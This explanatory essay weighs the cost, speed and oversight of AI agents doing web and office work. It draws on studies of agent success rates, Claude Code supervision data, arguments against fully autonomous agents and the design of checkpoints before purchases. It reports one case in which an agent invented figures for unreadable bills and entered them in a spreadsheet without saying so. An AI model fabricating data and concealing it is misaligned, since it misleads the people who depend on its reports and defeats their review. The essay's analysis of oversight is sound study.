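The main arguments for leaving an agent alone are speed and cost. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with professionals hired online on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. Three professionals did each task. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. A person charged $24.79 per task on average, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

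The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent couldn't read the figures in photographed bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem.

A cheap agent can still be worth trying if somebody checks its work and redoes the failures. Let $a$ be the cost of the agent's attempt, $k$ the cost of checking and $h$ the cost of having a person do the task. Delegating first saves money if

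$a + k + (1-p)h < h, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a+k}{h}$

The $2.39 agent breaks even at a 30% success rate if checking its work costs $5, and at 70% if checking costs $15. So a mediocre agent can save money on tasks that are quick to check, such as filling a cart, while a much better one may not on tasks that are slow to check, such as a long price comparison. The formula assumes that checking catches every failure, which is optimistic given the invented bills.

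Wang and colleagues also compared professionals who used AI in different ways. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. These results favor collaboration, but they come from very few people. About a quarter of the 48 human work sessions involved AI tools, and three-quarters of those used AI for single steps, which leaves about nine sessions in the faster group and three in the slower one. People also chose how to use AI, and the less skilled were more likely to hand over the whole task.

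Dividing a task between a person and an agent can work. In one example, the agent Manus failed at a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took the person alone. The person didn't need to watch Manus because they had helped before it started. A coffee buyer could likewise sign in to the shop and leave the rest to the agent.

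### How experienced users supervise agents

If supervision were mostly wasted effort, people should do less of it as they get to know an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found something more complicated among users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

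Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. It may also be that people who dislike agents give up long before their 750th session, and that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Of the interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

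At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people noticed the agent improving and intervened less as a result. The figures don't prove that fewer interventions cause better results, because the agent improved over those months.

A user's trust in an agent does not prove that the agent is reliable. By the summer of 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about commands. Some had learned that the agent was reliable, but others may have been tired of approving requests. Programmers can also use tests and saved versions of their work to catch and undo mistakes, while a shopper who orders the wrong thing has to rely on the store's returns policy.

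### Is collaboration a stopgap?

One view is that people should help web agents only until the agents can manage alone. The model supports this for failures of execution. As $p$ approaches 1, a person has fewer failures to repair and more good runs to spoil, while watching takes the same effort. The meta-analysis also supports this view, since pairs did worst where the AI was the stronger partner. A law paper, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), adds that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for having an agent, which is that it works by itself. Anthropic also sees signs that current agents could handle more independence than users give them.

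The best reply is that the tasks people give agents change. Someone whose agent buys coffee reliably may next ask it to plan a wedding, and it could succeed at that no more often than CowPilot did at forum posts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the estimated value of an average Claude Code task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. If people keep moving on to harder work, agents will always need help with some tasks, although they may stop needing it with any particular one.

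Better agents don't have to be more independent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent could still stop for approval before every payment. That is a good reason to keep certain approvals, but not to have a person watch an agent that rarely fails.

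### Preferences that only the user has

Another argument is that collaboration will last because agents can't learn what a user wants by getting better at clicking. In Visa's shopping test, even good models bought products without finding out everything the customer needed.

The Claude Code data fit this view. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice in the subject ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%.

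A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. But the gap in success between novices and everyone else remained when Anthropic compared similar tasks. It also makes sense that someone who knows what a good result looks like can steer an agent towards it.

The strongest objection is that a person can supply a preference without sharing control. A buyer can say "decaf, coarse grind" in four seconds and never see the browser. A buyer who forms a preference only after seeing the options needs a second exchange with the agent, but still doesn't have to watch it work.

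### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that doesn't depend on success rates. They rank AI systems by how much control people have given up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use, and higher still, which steps to take and when to stop. Only systems at the top level, which can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set, count as fully autonomous.

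Mitchell and colleagues argue that the language models inside agents make mistakes, which can compound when an agent takes many steps. Each new capability also increases the harm that errors and attackers can cause. An agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop could also empty the account. Developers can block some of this in advance while they control what code an agent can run, but they can't foresee everything it might do once it writes its own code without limits. Mitchell and colleagues see many likely harms from giving up the last of this control and no clear benefit. They also recall a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

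A supporter of autonomy could reply that Mitchell and colleagues' own analysis lists benefits that grow with autonomy, such as saving time and helping people who can't do a task themselves. Human control can also exist only in name, as when someone who has approved fifty harmless commands then approves a dangerous one. A software-enforced spending limit might protect the buyer much better.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept most of that. A spending limit is a constraint that people set, so an agent that obeys it is not fully autonomous in their sense. Their definition also excludes an ordinary web agent that can only click, type and scroll, even if it buys coffee while its owner sleeps. Agents that write their own programs to control the browser come closer to full autonomy, but a harness can still limit what those programs do. The paper is therefore an argument for limits that the agent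 can't remove, but it does not imply that somebody has to watch every purchase.

### Checking the work at the end

An agent could also work without interruption and show the result to the person, who can then check it when it suits them, review several jobs at once and judge the finished work instead of guessing from a half-filled form. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 software developers, found that the developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, but the reasoning applies well beyond it. For example, a spreadsheet of coffee prices does no harm if nobody reviews it until later.

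The objection to reviewing only the finished result is that it can hide how the agent produced it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and calls for supervision while the agent is working. The spreadsheet with the invented bills, for example, looked complete. But supervision during the run has also worked poorly, as the Magentic-UI sessions showed. A better final check may help more than watching the agent for longer. Someone who compares three entries with the original bills has a good chance of discovering that the agent made them up.

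Reviewing an agent's work at the end can't prevent harm that has already happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person provides no real control if they see the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters. A whole task can be risky even when few actions are irreversible. A classifier judged only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's API to be irreversible, but a purchase can take dozens of actions, and a single one can charge the card.

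The buyer can still leave the agent alone for the other steps, as long as it stops before placing the order. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists what such a stop requires: a clear boundary on what the agent may do, a checkpoint that reflects the risk, independent evidence for the person to judge by, and the power to halt the action. An agent's summary of the cart is not independent evidence, as the failed pizza order in the Magentic-UI sessions showed. The buyer should see the shop's own checkout page, showing the bag, grind, address and total, before anyone presses "Place order".
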